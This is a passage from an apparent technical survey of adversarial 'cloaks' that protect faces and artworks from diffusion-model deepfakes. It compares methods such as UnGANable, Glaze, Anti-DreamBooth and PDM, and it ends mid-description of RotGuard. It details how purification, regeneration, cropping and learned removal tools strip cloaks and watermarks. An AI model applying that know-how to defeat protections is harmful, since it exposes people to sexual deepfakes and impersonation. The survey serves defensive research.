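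The face case concerns UnGANable, a 2023 defence against deepfakes made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that predate diffusion models. To edit a photo with a GAN, the attacker first searches for the internal code that would make the GAN reproduce the photo, a step called inversion. The attacker can then change the face, for example its expression or age, by changing the code. UnGANable adds a cloak to the photo that sends the search to the wrong code, so the GAN reconstructs someone else.

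Pleimling and colleagues started with 500 faces and dropped those that UnGANable had failed to protect, so the attacker's success rate began at zero. The defender did not know which GAN the attacker would use, and the cloak could change each pixel value by at most about 15 out of 255. The researchers cleaned each picture, ran the inversion, and counted how often the reconstructed face matched the original person. Smoothing alone produced a match for 63% of the faces, and the best general model, Stable Diffusion 3, produced one for 78%.

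Two of the other case studies tested the same models on signals used to trace images. PRC is a watermark that a generator adds to images as it makes them. SIREN adds a signal to training images, and the signal is supposed to carry over into the output of any model fine-tuned on them. A high figure means the attack worked against UnGANable, while a low figure means it worked against PRC or SIREN.

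| Cleaning method | UnGANable: faces matched | PRC: watermarks still detected | SIREN: outputs still traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Smoothing | 63% | 100% | – |
| DiffPure | 48% | 28% | 10% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63% | 88% | 15% |
| SDXL | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 26% | 0.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 76% | 26% | 2% |

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger, more advanced models remove more protection. All three newer models did beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 in every column, though SDXL only barely did so on faces. But the order among the newer models varies by column, and size doesn't explain it. Stable Diffusion 3, with about 2 billion parameters, did slightly better on faces than FLUX.1, which has 12 billion. SDXL removed both tracing signals completely but changed the pictures more than FLUX.1 did.

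The researchers also tried OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o on the pictures that had defeated the open models. It cut the overall detection rate for PRC watermarks from 26% to 6%, but on faces it added less than one percentage point to the 78%. Its pictures were sharper than the originals, with an average face-quality score of 0.64 instead of 0.54, but it may have lost some identifying features when it redrew the faces. The trend towards stronger removal is therefore clearer for watermarks than for faces.

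This face test differs from Anti-DreamBooth's situation. It involved no fine-tuning, because UnGANable protects against inversion, and the 500 faces were generated by a GAN and belonged to no real person. The SIREN result is closer in one respect, because SIREN's signal, like a face cloak's effect, has to survive fine-tuning. Cleaning the images before training removed almost all of that signal.

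Pleimling and colleagues tried to adapt two protections, UnGANable and SIREN, to withstand this attack, but both attempts failed. For UnGANable, they ran the partly finished cloak through SDXL after every update, so that the next update would take the cleaning into account. On 17 pictures that the attack had already broken, this lowered the match rate only from 100% to 83%. The quantity that UnGANable maximizes normally keeps rising as the cloak improves, but here it levelled off after four updates. With a similar change to SIREN's procedure, cleaning still reduced detection from 99% to zero.

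A test on seventeen pictures with one cleaning model can't rule out a better design. Still, the flat curve fits the explanation above. If the purifier discards most of each update and replaces it with detail that varies from run to run, the defender learns little about which way to move the pixels. A more direct method would trace each pixel's effect through the whole purification, but Yang, Cao and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding when a large model is fine-tuned afterwards.

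### What tests on artists' styles add

Automatic scores can't show whether people would accept the results, and the most careful human test used artworks. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which also works on paintings to some extent. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones unlikely to appear much in the model's training data. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected images, once with the images unchanged and once after each of four cleaning or removal methods.

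Annotators then compared pairs of pictures, one from a model trained on an artist's protected art and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five people judged each pair, for ten captions per artist. In separate rounds, annotators chose which picture looked better and which matched the artist's style better. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the model trained on protected art. It would be near 0% if the protection were perfect and 50% if people could see no difference.

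The best single method, based on an upscaling model, had a median success rate above 40% against all three tools. Choosing the best of the four methods for each picture raised the rate above 50%. That comparison favours the attacker, who gets four attempts while the unprotected model gets one, but a real attacker can also try several methods and keep the best picture. Glaze partly failed even without cleaning. Pictures from Glaze-protected art won 30% of comparisons, whereas Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%. The researchers attribute the difference to small variations in the training software, which the defender cannot control.

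Much of this applies to faces, because Anti-DreamBooth is the same cloak in both settings and the attacker fine-tunes the same kind of model. The results for lesser-known artists matter most for private people, since the model doesn't already know most of the people whose photos someone might misuse. Glaze's makers had argued, in reply to an earlier attack, that purification has little effect for artists the model doesn't already know. Hönig and colleagues found success rates of 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones, so the attack did not depend on the model's prior knowledge.

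The art study's percentages don't apply to faces. A picture can match a style well even after a purifier has changed many details, but a face depends on small differences in shape and proportion, which the same purifier might alter. DiffPure did worse than plain smoothing in the UnGANable test, which shows that this can happen. The attacker in the art study also had 18 images per artist, while most face experiments use four or five.

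Face cloaks also have to meet a higher standard than art cloaks. An artist loses customers if the imitation is good enough to sell, so a cloak that leaves ugly blotches in the imitation still protects the artist. A face cloak has to make the person unrecognisable in the generated images, and the identity scores after purification suggest that current ones don't.

### One chance to protect, years to attack

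The defender chooses a cloak before publishing the photo, and the attacker can choose a purifier at any time afterwards. Hönig and colleagues argue that this puts the defender at a disadvantage that better engineering can't remove. Even if the defender replaces an old photo with a better-protected copy, the old one may remain in an archive or on an attacker's disk.

After the study ended, Glaze's makers released version 2.0, but the same attacks defeated it too. The researchers then disclosed their methods, and the makers designed version 2.1 specifically to counter them. Artworks already published with earlier versions remained as vulnerable as before. In UT San Antonio's *New study warns that everyday AI tools…*, Bimal Viswanath, one of the researchers behind the general-model attack, says "you can't fix it afterwards" once a protected picture is out.

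Some protections fail without any wait. The most successful attacks in the art study used only techniques that existed before the protections came out, and simple smoothing defeats UnGANable for most faces. But waiting gives the attacker more options. UnGANable appeared in 2023, before FLUX.1 existed, so it could not have been tested against that model. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a new purifier came out every six months and each had an independent 20% chance of defeating a given cloak, the chance that at least one would work within five years would be 89%. Real purifiers resemble one another too much to be independent, but the attacker still needs only one that works.

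Once a protection tool is published, attackers can run their own images through it and train a network on the before-and-after pairs. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a removal tool this way. It learns the pattern a protection leaves, detects which images carry it, and subtracts an estimate of it. For NightShade, a tool that alters artworks to corrupt models trained on them, it detected 99.98% of protected images with no false alarms.

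An attacker who could only detect face cloaks would still benefit, because they could train on just the unprotected photos in a mixed collection. LightShed's published results are for artworks, though, and it may remove protection less reliably than it detects it. When Pleimling and colleagues applied it to images protected by Mist, participants preferred pictures made from unprotected images in more than 85% of comparisons, so much of the damage remained visible. Keeping a cloaking tool secret would block this kind of attack, but millions of people can't easily use a secret tool, and secrecy wouldn't stop a purifier that doesn't depend on the cloak's design.

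### Moving the cloak to other parts of the picture

Defenders have mostly responded by changing where in the picture they put the cloak. An image combines low frequencies, which are broad changes in light and colour, with high frequencies, which are edges and fine texture. Onikubo and Matsui (2024), in *High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth*, reasoned that strong changes along edges would be hard to remove and hard to notice. Their method, HF-ADB, lets 3% to 5% of the pixels change by up to half their full range and keeps the rest of the cloak very weak.

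In their example pictures, odd patterns remained on the generated faces after purification, but the scores did not differ significantly from those for purified Anti-DreamBooth photos. The researchers suggest that existing measures can't detect such flaws. Chen and colleagues found that HF-ADB's fine ripples tend to survive purification but provide little protection even without it. The identity score was 0.65 before purification and between 0.63 and 0.65 afterwards. When the extended study combined HF-ADB with SimAC, 87% of pictures had no face before purification. After purification, every picture had one, and the identity score was 0.66.

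Yang, Cao and colleagues designed AntiPure, a cloak that attacks the purifier instead of the later fine-tuning. It pushes the purifier to add fine texture to its output and makes it harder for the purifier to estimate how much noise to remove at each step. The team gives three reasons why this is more difficult than attacking DreamBooth. The purifiers they studied work directly on pixels, so they lack the autoencoder that makes Stable Diffusion easy to disturb. Their weights are fixed, so the cloaked photo can't create the false associations that spoil fine-tuning. And because a purifier starts from the photo itself, the picture's overall structure is already in place and only details are open to attack.

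AntiPure's gain over Anti-DreamBooth was small in their experiments. After purification and DreamBooth training, AntiPure lowered the identity score to 0.61 on CelebA-HQ, compared with 0.64 for Anti-DreamBooth, and to 0.55 on VGGFace2, compared with 0.59. AntiPure's effect grew stronger the longer the purifier ran, while Anti-DreamBooth's faded. The researchers say that AntiPure may not hide the person's identity but leaves enough artifacts for people to recognise a picture as fake. That could help against disinformation, but it does much less for the victim of a sexual deepfake. The method also depends on the defender knowing the purifier, and an attacker can switch to another one.

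Low frequencies look more promising because purifiers have to keep the broad structure of a photo. Cloaks end up in high frequencies partly because JPEG compression rounds numbers, which gives the optimizer no information about how a small change in a pixel would affect the compressed photo. The optimizer therefore puts much of the cloak into fine detail, which compression then partly discards. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) lets the optimizer account for the rounding, which moves the cloak into low and middle frequencies. This addresses ordinary compression, a much weaker test than regeneration by an image model. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) computes its changes in the image's compressed latent representation instead of its pixels. It reports that personalization still failed after light and moderate use of DiffPure, but that stronger purification weakened the protection.

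The best evidence that low-frequency changes survive cleaning comes from signals used to trace images. VINE, a low-frequency watermark, was the hardest of these for general models to remove, and FLUX.1 reduced its detection rate only from 100% to 88%. But Pleimling and colleagues noticed that VINE's changes were concentrated near the picture's borders, and cropping the picture very slightly reduced detection to 7%.

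*SpectralCanary* (Ho, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) blends a little of one secret image's low-frequency content into every picture in a collection, rather than using individual patterns. A model fine-tuned on the collection then produces images with a faint trace of the secret image. In tests on Pokémon artwork, 30 generated pictures were enough to tell correctly whether a model had been fine-tuned on the collection in 95% of cases on average, and in all cases when a diffusion model had regenerated the training images first. One change to the training procedure reduced accuracy for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 59%, close to chance.

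SpectralCanary works because the model learns normally from the altered images and picks up the trace in the process. A cloak has to prevent that learning, and a weak low-frequency signal that survives cleaning may do nothing to prevent it. The tests also used large collections and no face datasets. For a person with a few photos online, such a trace could at best help show that a model had trained on those photos, and only if somebody could obtain pictures from that model.

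## The protective diffusion model of November 2026

Anti-DreamBooth and many later cloaks are designed to make the attacker's model as wrong as possible about each photo. Park and colleagues argue that making it wrong in the same way about every photo matters more. Their protective diffusion model (PDM), published in November 2026, applies this idea and protected faces better than nine earlier methods in their own comparison. They trained one network that can cloak any new photo in about a second.

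### The error that drives fine-tuning

Park and colleagues call the error in a model's noise prediction the denoising residual:

r = ε̂ − ε

As before, ε̂ is the predicted noise and ε the actual noise, so the training loss is the squared length of r, ‖r‖². To lower the loss, the attacker's software computes how it changes with each weight in the model:

∇L = 2 Jᵀ r

The attacker's gradient is the product of J and r. J is a table in which each entry gives the effect of a small change in one weight on one number in the prediction. It depends on which weights the attacker trains, so it differs between full DreamBooth and LoRA. At the start of training, r is the same in both cases because the attacker hasn't changed the model yet. A defender who shapes r therefore doesn't need to guess which weights the attacker will train.

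The argument is exact only for the first training step. Training then changes the model and its residuals, so an objective computed on the original model is a proxy for what happens in later steps.

### One direction for every photo

The idea of giving all the photos a shared error comes from an earlier cloak, ACE. In *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023) proposed the explanation that fine-tuning teaches a model to compensate for a cloak's error. To make that error consistent, ACE pulls the model's prediction for every photo towards the latent of one picture, a busy, high-contrast repeating pattern.

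They checked the account by comparing the original model's error on cloaked photos with the fine-tuned model's error on clean ones. With ACE, the errors had a cosine similarity of −0.30, so the fine-tuned model had learned an error that pointed partly in the opposite direction to the original model's. This fits the account, though the correlation is modest.

ACE's results depended heavily on the details of its design. With a budget of only 4 out of 255 and a LoRA attacker, ACE prevented detectable faces in 100% of the generated pictures, compared with 33% for Anti-DreamBooth. Changing the target picture lowered ACE's rate to 75%, and adding a term aimed at the autoencoder lowered it to 7%. The test covered only five people.

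### Projection instead of exact matching

PDM also uses one target image, but it works with the residual of that image instead of its latent. Park and colleagues added noise to the target image 100 times, recorded the model's residual each time, and averaged the results into a fixed target residual, rₜ. They then needed a way to push the residual of each cloaked photo, rₚ, in that direction. One option is to make the two match, by minimizing the squared distance between them:

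‖rₚ − rₜ‖² = ‖rₚ‖² − 2⟨rₚ, rₜ⟩ + ‖rₜ‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when both residuals are large and point the same way. Minimizing the expression increases this product, as the defender wants, but also reduces ‖rₚ‖², the attacker's training loss.

The target residual projection loss (TRP) leaves that term out:

L_TRP = −⟨rₚ, rₜ⟩ / ‖rₜ‖

The fraction measures how far rₚ extends in the direction of rₜ. Minimizing the loss makes rₚ extend as far as possible in that direction, and nothing in the formula limits how far.

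Suppose a residual had only two numbers. The target residual is (1, 0) and the photo's residual is (3, 4), so the attacker's loss starts at 3² + 4² = 25. Exact matching would move the photo's residual to (1, 0), which cuts the loss to 1. Projection would reward a move to (6, 4), which doubles the error in the chosen direction and raises the loss to 52.

Park and colleagues compared the two objectives on ten people. They optimized the cloaks directly, without the PDM network, and used the same target residual for both. On unprotected photos, the residual averaged 40.5 in size, and the combined score, FSS, was 0.406.

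| Budget (out of 255) | Exact matching: residual size | Exact matching: FSS | Projection: residual size | Projection: FSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6 | 0.434 | 43.0 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 36.9 | 0.464 | 46.0 | 0.338 |
| 8 | 34.5 | 0.457 | 49.8 | 0.134 |
| 12 | 33.2 | 0.360 | 52.1 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 32.5 | 0.316 | 53.7 | 0.035 |

Exact matching shrank the residual at every budget, as the formula predicts. At budgets up to 8, the attacker's models scored slightly higher than models trained on unprotected photos. Projection improved with every increase in the budget but had little effect at 4 or below, where a cloak is hardest to see.

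Projection alone is not enough. When Park and colleagues projected onto ACE's target latent instead of the target residual, the residual grew almost as much, to 51.4, but FSS fell only to 0.247. Squared error with the same latent gave an FSS of 0.255. They conclude that the target residual provides a better direction, but the experiment doesn't show why. They also used the same target image throughout, and ACE's results suggest that the choice of target can matter a lot.

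### A network that generates cloaks

Optimizing the projection loss separately for each photo, using projected gradient steps like those in Anti-DreamBooth, takes about ten seconds. PDM replaces this optimization with a fairly small network of 36 million parameters. The network is a diffusion model that generates cloaks instead of pictures. Given the clean photo and the target residual, it starts from random noise and removes noise over 50 steps until a cloak remains.

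Training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, the network learns to imitate the slower ten-second optimization, called the teacher. Park and colleagues ran the teacher on 5,000 face photos and 5,000 artworks, none from the people or artists in their tests. They varied the number and size of the teacher's steps because a teacher with fixed settings produces almost the same kind of cloak every time, which gives a diffusion model little variety to learn from. The network then learned to recover the teacher's cloaks from noisy versions of them, given the matching photo.

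A network that only imitates can't be expected to beat its teacher, and this one fell well short. The second stage therefore trains it on the projection loss directly:

1. The network generates a cloak for a photo.
2. The software picks two of the later steps in that process and works out the finished cloak that each step predicts.
3. It adds each predicted cloak to the photo and applies a random light purification, which may be JPEG compression, resizing, added noise or nothing at all.
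4. It computes the projection loss on the processed photo and adjusts the network to lower it.

Training rewards the network only for protection that survives the processing. Earlier methods can do something similar, but they must repeat the work for every photo, while PDM does it once, during training. Both stages, including the teacher's work, took about 34 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards.

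On ten people, the full PDM reached an identity score of 0.118, with no face in 41% of the pictures. Distillation alone gave 0.171 and 21%, and the second stage alone gave 0.175 and 24%. Leaving out the random purification also weakened protection on unprocessed photos, raising the identity score to 0.136. Park and colleagues suspect that varying the purification makes the cloak depend less on the exact state of the original model, which the attacker's training soon changes.

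### Comparison with nine earlier methods

The main test used 20 people from CelebA-HQ with four photos each. Every method had a budget of 12 out of 255. The attacker trained a LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the defender also used as the surrogate, and generated 16 pictures of each person.

The nine earlier methods are PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM, ACE, Anti-DreamBooth, CAAT, SDS, RID and *MetaCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023). CAAT attacks the layers that connect the caption to the picture. SDS makes a cloak designed to look more natural, RID uses a network that produces a cloak in a single pass, and *MetaCloak* is designed to withstand simple processing.

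| Method | Seconds per photo | No face found | Identity score | FSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 3% | 0.454 | 0.443 |
| SDS | 5 | 1% | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| RID | 0.3 | 5% | 0.380 | 0.362 |
| CAAT | 30 | 3% | 0.358 | 0.346 |
| AdvDM | 11 | 0% | 0.346 | 0.345 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 | 3% | 0.343 | 0.331 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92 | 5% | 0.325 | 0.311 |
| ACE | 34 | 14% | 0.214 | 0.185 |
| Mist | 11 | 13% | 0.177 | 0.152 |
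| PhotoGuard | 4 | 16% | 0.175 | 0.151 |
| PDM | 1 | 39% | 0.106 | 0.061 |

PDM's FSS is less than half that of the best earlier method. About 61% of its pictures still contain a face, but on average those faces look much less like the person than any other method's. The results also support the idea of a shared direction, since the methods that push towards a fixed target image (PhotoGuard, Mist and ACE) protect far better than those that raise the error in no set direction (AdvDM, Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak).

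PDM's cloak was slightly more visible than the others on LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. That extra visibility could have explained its stronger protection, so Park and colleagues also tested a weakened version. It was less visible than every earlier cloak except SDS, and its FSS was still only 0.084.

Park and colleagues ran all the earlier methods themselves, using the official code for most of them and changing only the budget and the surrogate. This is reasonable but may not show each method at its best. MetaCloak, for example, did much better against full fine-tuning in its developers' own test on Replicate, a commercial training service, where it cut a face detector's average confidence from 98.9% to 21.8%. It was less effective there against LoRA training.

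PDM's speed matters most for platforms. A site with a million uploads a day would need about 12 graphics cards to run PDM, compared with over 1,000 for Anti-DreamBooth. With five steps instead of 50, PDM takes 0.16 seconds and still protects better than the nine earlier methods.

### What survives processing

The remaining tests cover only ten people. In the first test, the attacker processed the photos before training. The table gives FSS, and its second column shows how the same processing affects uncloaked photos.

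| Processing | No cloak | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM without purification in training | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.338 | 0.209 | 0.123 |
| Resizing | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.366 | 0.339 | 0.292 | 0.176 |
| Blur | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.379 | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| WebP compression | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.362 | 0.221 |
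| Regeneration, first model | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| Regeneration, second model | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.430 | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.373 |

JPEG compression removes almost all the protection from PhotoGuard, the best of the earlier methods on unprocessed photos, but PDM keeps most of its effect. PDM also remains fairly effective after blurring or WebP compression, neither of which was used in its training. WebP, a compression format common on websites, weakens it most. PDM reduces FSS by 83% on unprocessed photos, but by only 49% after WebP compression. A website that converts uploads to WebP could unintentionally weaken the cloak this much.

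MetaCloak is the only earlier method in the table that loses little protection under most of the light processing, although it starts with less. It computes each cloak on a pool of five surrogate models at different stages of fine-tuning, applying random changes such as blurring and cropping during the computation. Liu and colleagues measured what each part contributes when the attacker processes the photos. The face detector's average confidence was 0.88 with an Anti-DreamBooth cloak, 0.79 with only the pool added, 0.52 with only the random changes and 0.43 with both, so the random changes accounted for most of the drop. In another test, however, a network that sharpens low-resolution photos raised the detector's confidence from 0.30 to 0.88, compared with 0.90 for unprotected photos.

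Regeneration also defeats PDM. With the first model, FSS is 0.411 with the cloak and 0.408 without it. With the second, it is 0.373 with the cloak and 0.389 without it, an advantage too small to mean much with ten people, since light processing alone moved the scores of unprotected photos by more than that. Training made PDM resistant to simple changes like those used in training, but not to a model that redraws the photo.

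Park and colleagues suggest including regeneration in the second training stage. The extra computation would happen during training, so users would still wait only a second. It is uncertain whether this would work. Pleimling and colleagues tried to adapt UnGANable and SIREN in this way and failed with both, although neither method is a trained network like PDM.

The tests also leave out an attacker who adapts to PDM specifically. Park and colleagues plan to release the code and the trained network, which an attacker could use to produce any number of pairs of photos with and without the cloak. LightShed's makers used such pairs to train their removal tool for artworks. Because PDM pushes every photo in the same direction, its cloaks may resemble each other more than older cloaks do, which could make them easier to recognise and subtract.

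### Other versions of Stable Diffusion

For the same ten people, Park and colleagues reused the cloaks made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against attackers who trained two other models.

| Attacker's model | No cloak | Anti-DreamBooth | ACE | PhotoGuard | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.406 | 0.308 | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.070 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.454 | 0.338 | 0.313 | 0.191 | 0.076 |
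| SDXL | 0.662 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.687 | 0.461 |

PDM keeps almost all of its protective effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is closely related to the surrogate model. SDXL has a quite different architecture, and PDM is the only method in the table that still provides any protection there, lowering FSS by about 30%.

But SDXL also produces much better likenesses to begin with. An attacker who trains SDXL on PDM's cloaked photos gets a score of 0.461, higher than the 0.406 from training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on unprotected photos, so switching to the larger model more than cancels the protection. Many attackers already use SDXL. Flux is nearly as popular, but Park and colleagues used it only to regenerate photos, not as the attacker's model.

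### Three other recent designs

PDM's comparison leaves out several other recent cloaks, which try different ways to protect a face.

SEAL, the sparse cloak from Yang and colleagues, is designed to be harder to see. For each number in the latent, the autoencoder produces a central value and a spread around it. SEAL widens these spreads, which makes the latent a less reliable record of the face. Its optimizer chooses which 5% of the pixels to change and how to change them, and a penalty keeps the changes from clustering around the eyes, nose and mouth. The identity score was 0.07 with optimized positions and 0.68 with random ones, about the same as with no protection. Reducing the share of changed pixels from 5% to 4% sharply weakened the protection, raising the score from 0.07 to 0.28.

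*Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (HAA; Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make the generated pictures ugly. It uses two scoring networks, one trained on people's preferences between whole images and the other trained to prefer original faces to damaged ones. HAA adds both scores to an alternating procedure like Anti-DreamBooth's, so that the cloak pushes the surrogate model towards pictures that score badly. The benefit depends on the scoring networks, since it disappeared when random numbers replaced their scores.

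HAA cut the average face similarity on CelebA-HQ from 0.498 to 0.117, but this result is weaker than it looks because the average counts every picture without a face as zero. Only 28.1% of the pictures had a face, and dividing 0.117 by 0.281 gives a similarity of about 0.42 for those pictures, not far below the unprotected level. HAA did better on VGGFace2, where the same calculation gives about 0.25. Including one clean photo among the four also weakened HAA, raising the average from 0.117 to 0.290.

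TAFAP takes a different approach and makes the attacker's model learn somebody else. In Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, the defender first fine-tunes a model on photos of a chosen substitute and saves its weights after every training step. The defender then starts from one of these saved versions, trains it for k steps on the cloaked photos, and compares the result with the version that trained for the same k steps on the substitute:

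L = ‖W_cloaked,i+k − W_substitute,i+k‖² / ‖W_substitute,i+k − W_substitute,i‖²

W is the weights and i is the starting step. The denominator measures how far the substitute's training moved the weights over those steps, which keeps the loss on a similar scale throughout. The optimizer adjusts the pixels to lower this loss, so that training on the cloaked photos changes the model as training on the substitute would. ACE and the targeted version of Anti-DreamBooth use the model's state at one moment at a time, and Lee and colleagues argue that later training weakens their effect.

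In tests with 12 photos per person on Stable Diffusion 1.4, similarity to the protected person fell from 0.536 to 0.202, and similarity to the substitute rose from 0.042 to 0.393. Every picture contained a face of normal quality. A recognisable substitute could serve as evidence that somebody had trained on the protected photos. The substitute would need to be an invented face, because otherwise the defence would redirect a sexual deepfake from one real person to another.

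The three designs and PDM were tested in very different ways. The table gives each study's own likeness score, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. HAA's figures in the first four rows come from a test with a smaller budget, about 5 out of 255.

| Test | PDM | SEAL | HAA | TAFAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Cloak, no processing | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
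| Cloak, JPEG compression | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.30 to 0.43 |
| Cloak, diffusion purifier or regeneration | 0.37 to 0.41 | no test | 0.38 | no test |
| Cloak, SDXL | 0.46 | 0.56 | no test | no test |
| Cloak, Stable Diffusion 3 | no test | no test | 0.34 | no test |
| Cloak, FLUX | no test | no test | 0.38 | no test |

SEAL's protection is nearly invisible, but this makes it easy to remove. JPEG compression, blur and resizing each bring the identity score back almost to the unprotected level, so an ordinary upload could remove the protection before an attacker saw the photo. SEAL does better in one respect on SDXL, where 69% of the generated pictures had no face. The faces in the rest had an average identity score of 0.56, which suggests that about three in ten attempts would give the attacker a fairly close likeness.

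HAA seems to keep some effect after the diffusion purifier DiffPure, with a similarity of 0.38 compared with 0.50 for unprotected photos. But Wang and colleagues did not run the unprotected photos through DiffPure, so part of the difference may come from the purifier. Their results for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are even harder to interpret because they give no scores for unprotected photos on those models. Two older cloaks scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than HAA on Stable Diffusion 3 and about 0.02 higher on FLUX. Either all three cloaks protect to a similar degree or none protects much, and the weak transfer of other cloaks to SDXL makes the second explanation more likely.

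TAFAP's only evidence from another model is a set of example pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which look noticeably different from the protected person but resemble the substitute to varying degrees. Resizing the protected photos can raise the similarity to the protected person to 0.496, close to the 0.536 measured without protection. Copying another person's training path seems to need a more precise cloak than spoiling the training does, and simple processing is enough to disturb the cloak.

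## Tools that copy a face from one photo without training

The cloaks described so far mostly work by disrupting training, which zero-shot personalization doesn't require. The attacker gives a ready-made tool one reference photo and a caption, and the tool produces new pictures of that person without changing any model weights. Cui and colleagues' evidence from 4chan suggests that private people are at risk mainly from tools of this kind. Partial protection is less useful against these tools because the attacker needs only one uncloaked photo.

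### How the face reaches the generator

An identity encoder is a network that turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers, called an identity vector. It is often a face-recognition network, trained to give similar vectors for photos of the same person and different vectors for different people. *DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the main designs. IP-Adapter FaceID and InstantID, two widely used tools, rely on versions of ArcFace, which researchers also use to compute identity scores. The original IP-Adapter uses CLIP's image network, and newer tools such as PhotoMaker and PuLID combine both kinds of network.

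The vector steers the generator through cross-attention, the mechanism that also connects a caption to a picture. Each patch of the unfinished picture produces a query, and each word of the caption produces a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value goes into that patch. IP-Adapter adds a second set of keys and values, computed from the reference photo:

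output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V + λ softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d) V′

Q holds the queries, each of length d. K and V come from the caption, and K′ and V′ come from the photo. The softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to 1, and λ sets how strongly the photo counts. The tool's makers train the extra layers once, on many images, and the layers then work for new faces.

The encoder's weights are fixed, so the defender doesn't have to anticipate how training will change them. A small change to the photo is enough if it makes the encoder produce the wrong vector. But the defender still has to guess which encoder the attacker's tool uses.

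Two related kinds of tool also work from a single photo. Direct editing changes parts of a picture, such as the background or the person's clothes, and usually starts from an encoding of the whole photo instead of an identity vector. Portrait animation turns a photo into a video of the person talking, with lip movements that match an audio recording. A cloak designed for one kind of tool may have no effect on another. For example, *NullEdit* (2026), a defence against editing, notes that Anti-DreamBooth and similar cloaks don't directly constrain an editor whose weights stay fixed.

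### Cloaks aimed at the encoder

*IDProtector* (2024), an early cloak of this type, aims to stop later tools from extracting the correct facial features from a photo. Its network takes the photo, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and outputs a cloak in a single pass. The software then scales the cloak back up and adds it to the original photo.

DLADiff, from November 2025, adds two cloaks to the same photo, one against fine-tuning and one against identity encoders. The cloak against fine-tuning extends Anti-DreamBooth's alternating procedure with a second surrogate model, which the defender has already fine-tuned on clean photos of the person. This model's attention concentrates on the eyes, nose and mouth. The optimizer changes the pixels to make the other surrogate's attention differ from this pattern as much as possible, and then to raise the usual noise-prediction loss.

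The cloak against encoders comes second, because further optimization for fine-tuning could erase it. It maximizes

L = 1 − Σᵢ cos(Eᵢ(x′ + δ), Eᵢ(x))

Here x is the original face, x′ is the face with the first cloak, δ is the new change, and each Eᵢ is a different encoder, which the method also weights. Raising L pushes the cloaked face's vector away from the real face's vector. The budgets are 7 out of 255 for the first cloak and 11 for the second, so changes within the face can reach a total of 18.

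Jia and colleagues tested the encoder cloak on 100 people, using IP-Adapter FaceID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and InstantID on SDXL. Cloaks designed against fine-tuning barely affected the encoders. On CelebA-HQ, the vector of a photo cloaked with Anti-DreamBooth was about 0.96 similar to the original photo's vector. The generated pictures scored 0.41 with FaceID and 0.61 with InstantID, about the same as without an encoder cloak. DLADiff lowered the vector similarity to 0.09 and the picture scores to 0.04 with FaceID and 0.05 with InstantID.

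These are the lowest zero-shot scores in any of the studies, but they may reflect an easy test. Jia and colleagues don't name the encoders they optimized against. If those included the encoders inside FaceID and InstantID, the test shows only that the defence works when the defender correctly guesses which encoder the tool uses. They also report no test with compressed or purified photos.

DLADiff's results against DreamBooth are mixed. On CelebA-HQ, it left a detectable face in 20% of the generated pictures, compared with 85% for Anti-DreamBooth at the same budget. It also lowered the identity score from 0.58 to 0.10. Across the methods in that test, however, the score falls almost in proportion to the share of pictures with a detectable face, which suggests that the average counts a missing face as zero. If so, the faces that did appear averaged about 0.48, fairly close to the unprotected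 level. With a portrait caption on VGGFace2, DLADiff did worse than Anti-DreamBooth on both measures.

### RotGuard and the claim of broad protection

*RotGuard* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims to protect against nine personalization methods across two types of generator, U-Nets and transformers. Stable Diffusion models up to SDXL use a U-Net, a convolutional network with some attention layers. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use transformers, which consist mainly of attention layers.

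Their idea comes from an experiment on the queries in cross-attention. They changed the lengths of the queries, rotated all of them together, or rotated each one independently. In their example pictures, only the independent rotations destroyed the likeness, which suggests that the angles between queries matter more than their lengths or overall direction. RotGuard's objective has three parts:

- **Encoder term.** This pushes the photo's vectors away from the originals in CLIP and in FaceNet, a face-recognition network.
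- **Query term.** The software computes the cosine similarity between every pair of queries and arranges the results in a table, G = Q̂Q̂ᵀ, where Q̂ holds the queries scaled to equal length. The term rewards a large difference between the tables for the cloaked and original photos.
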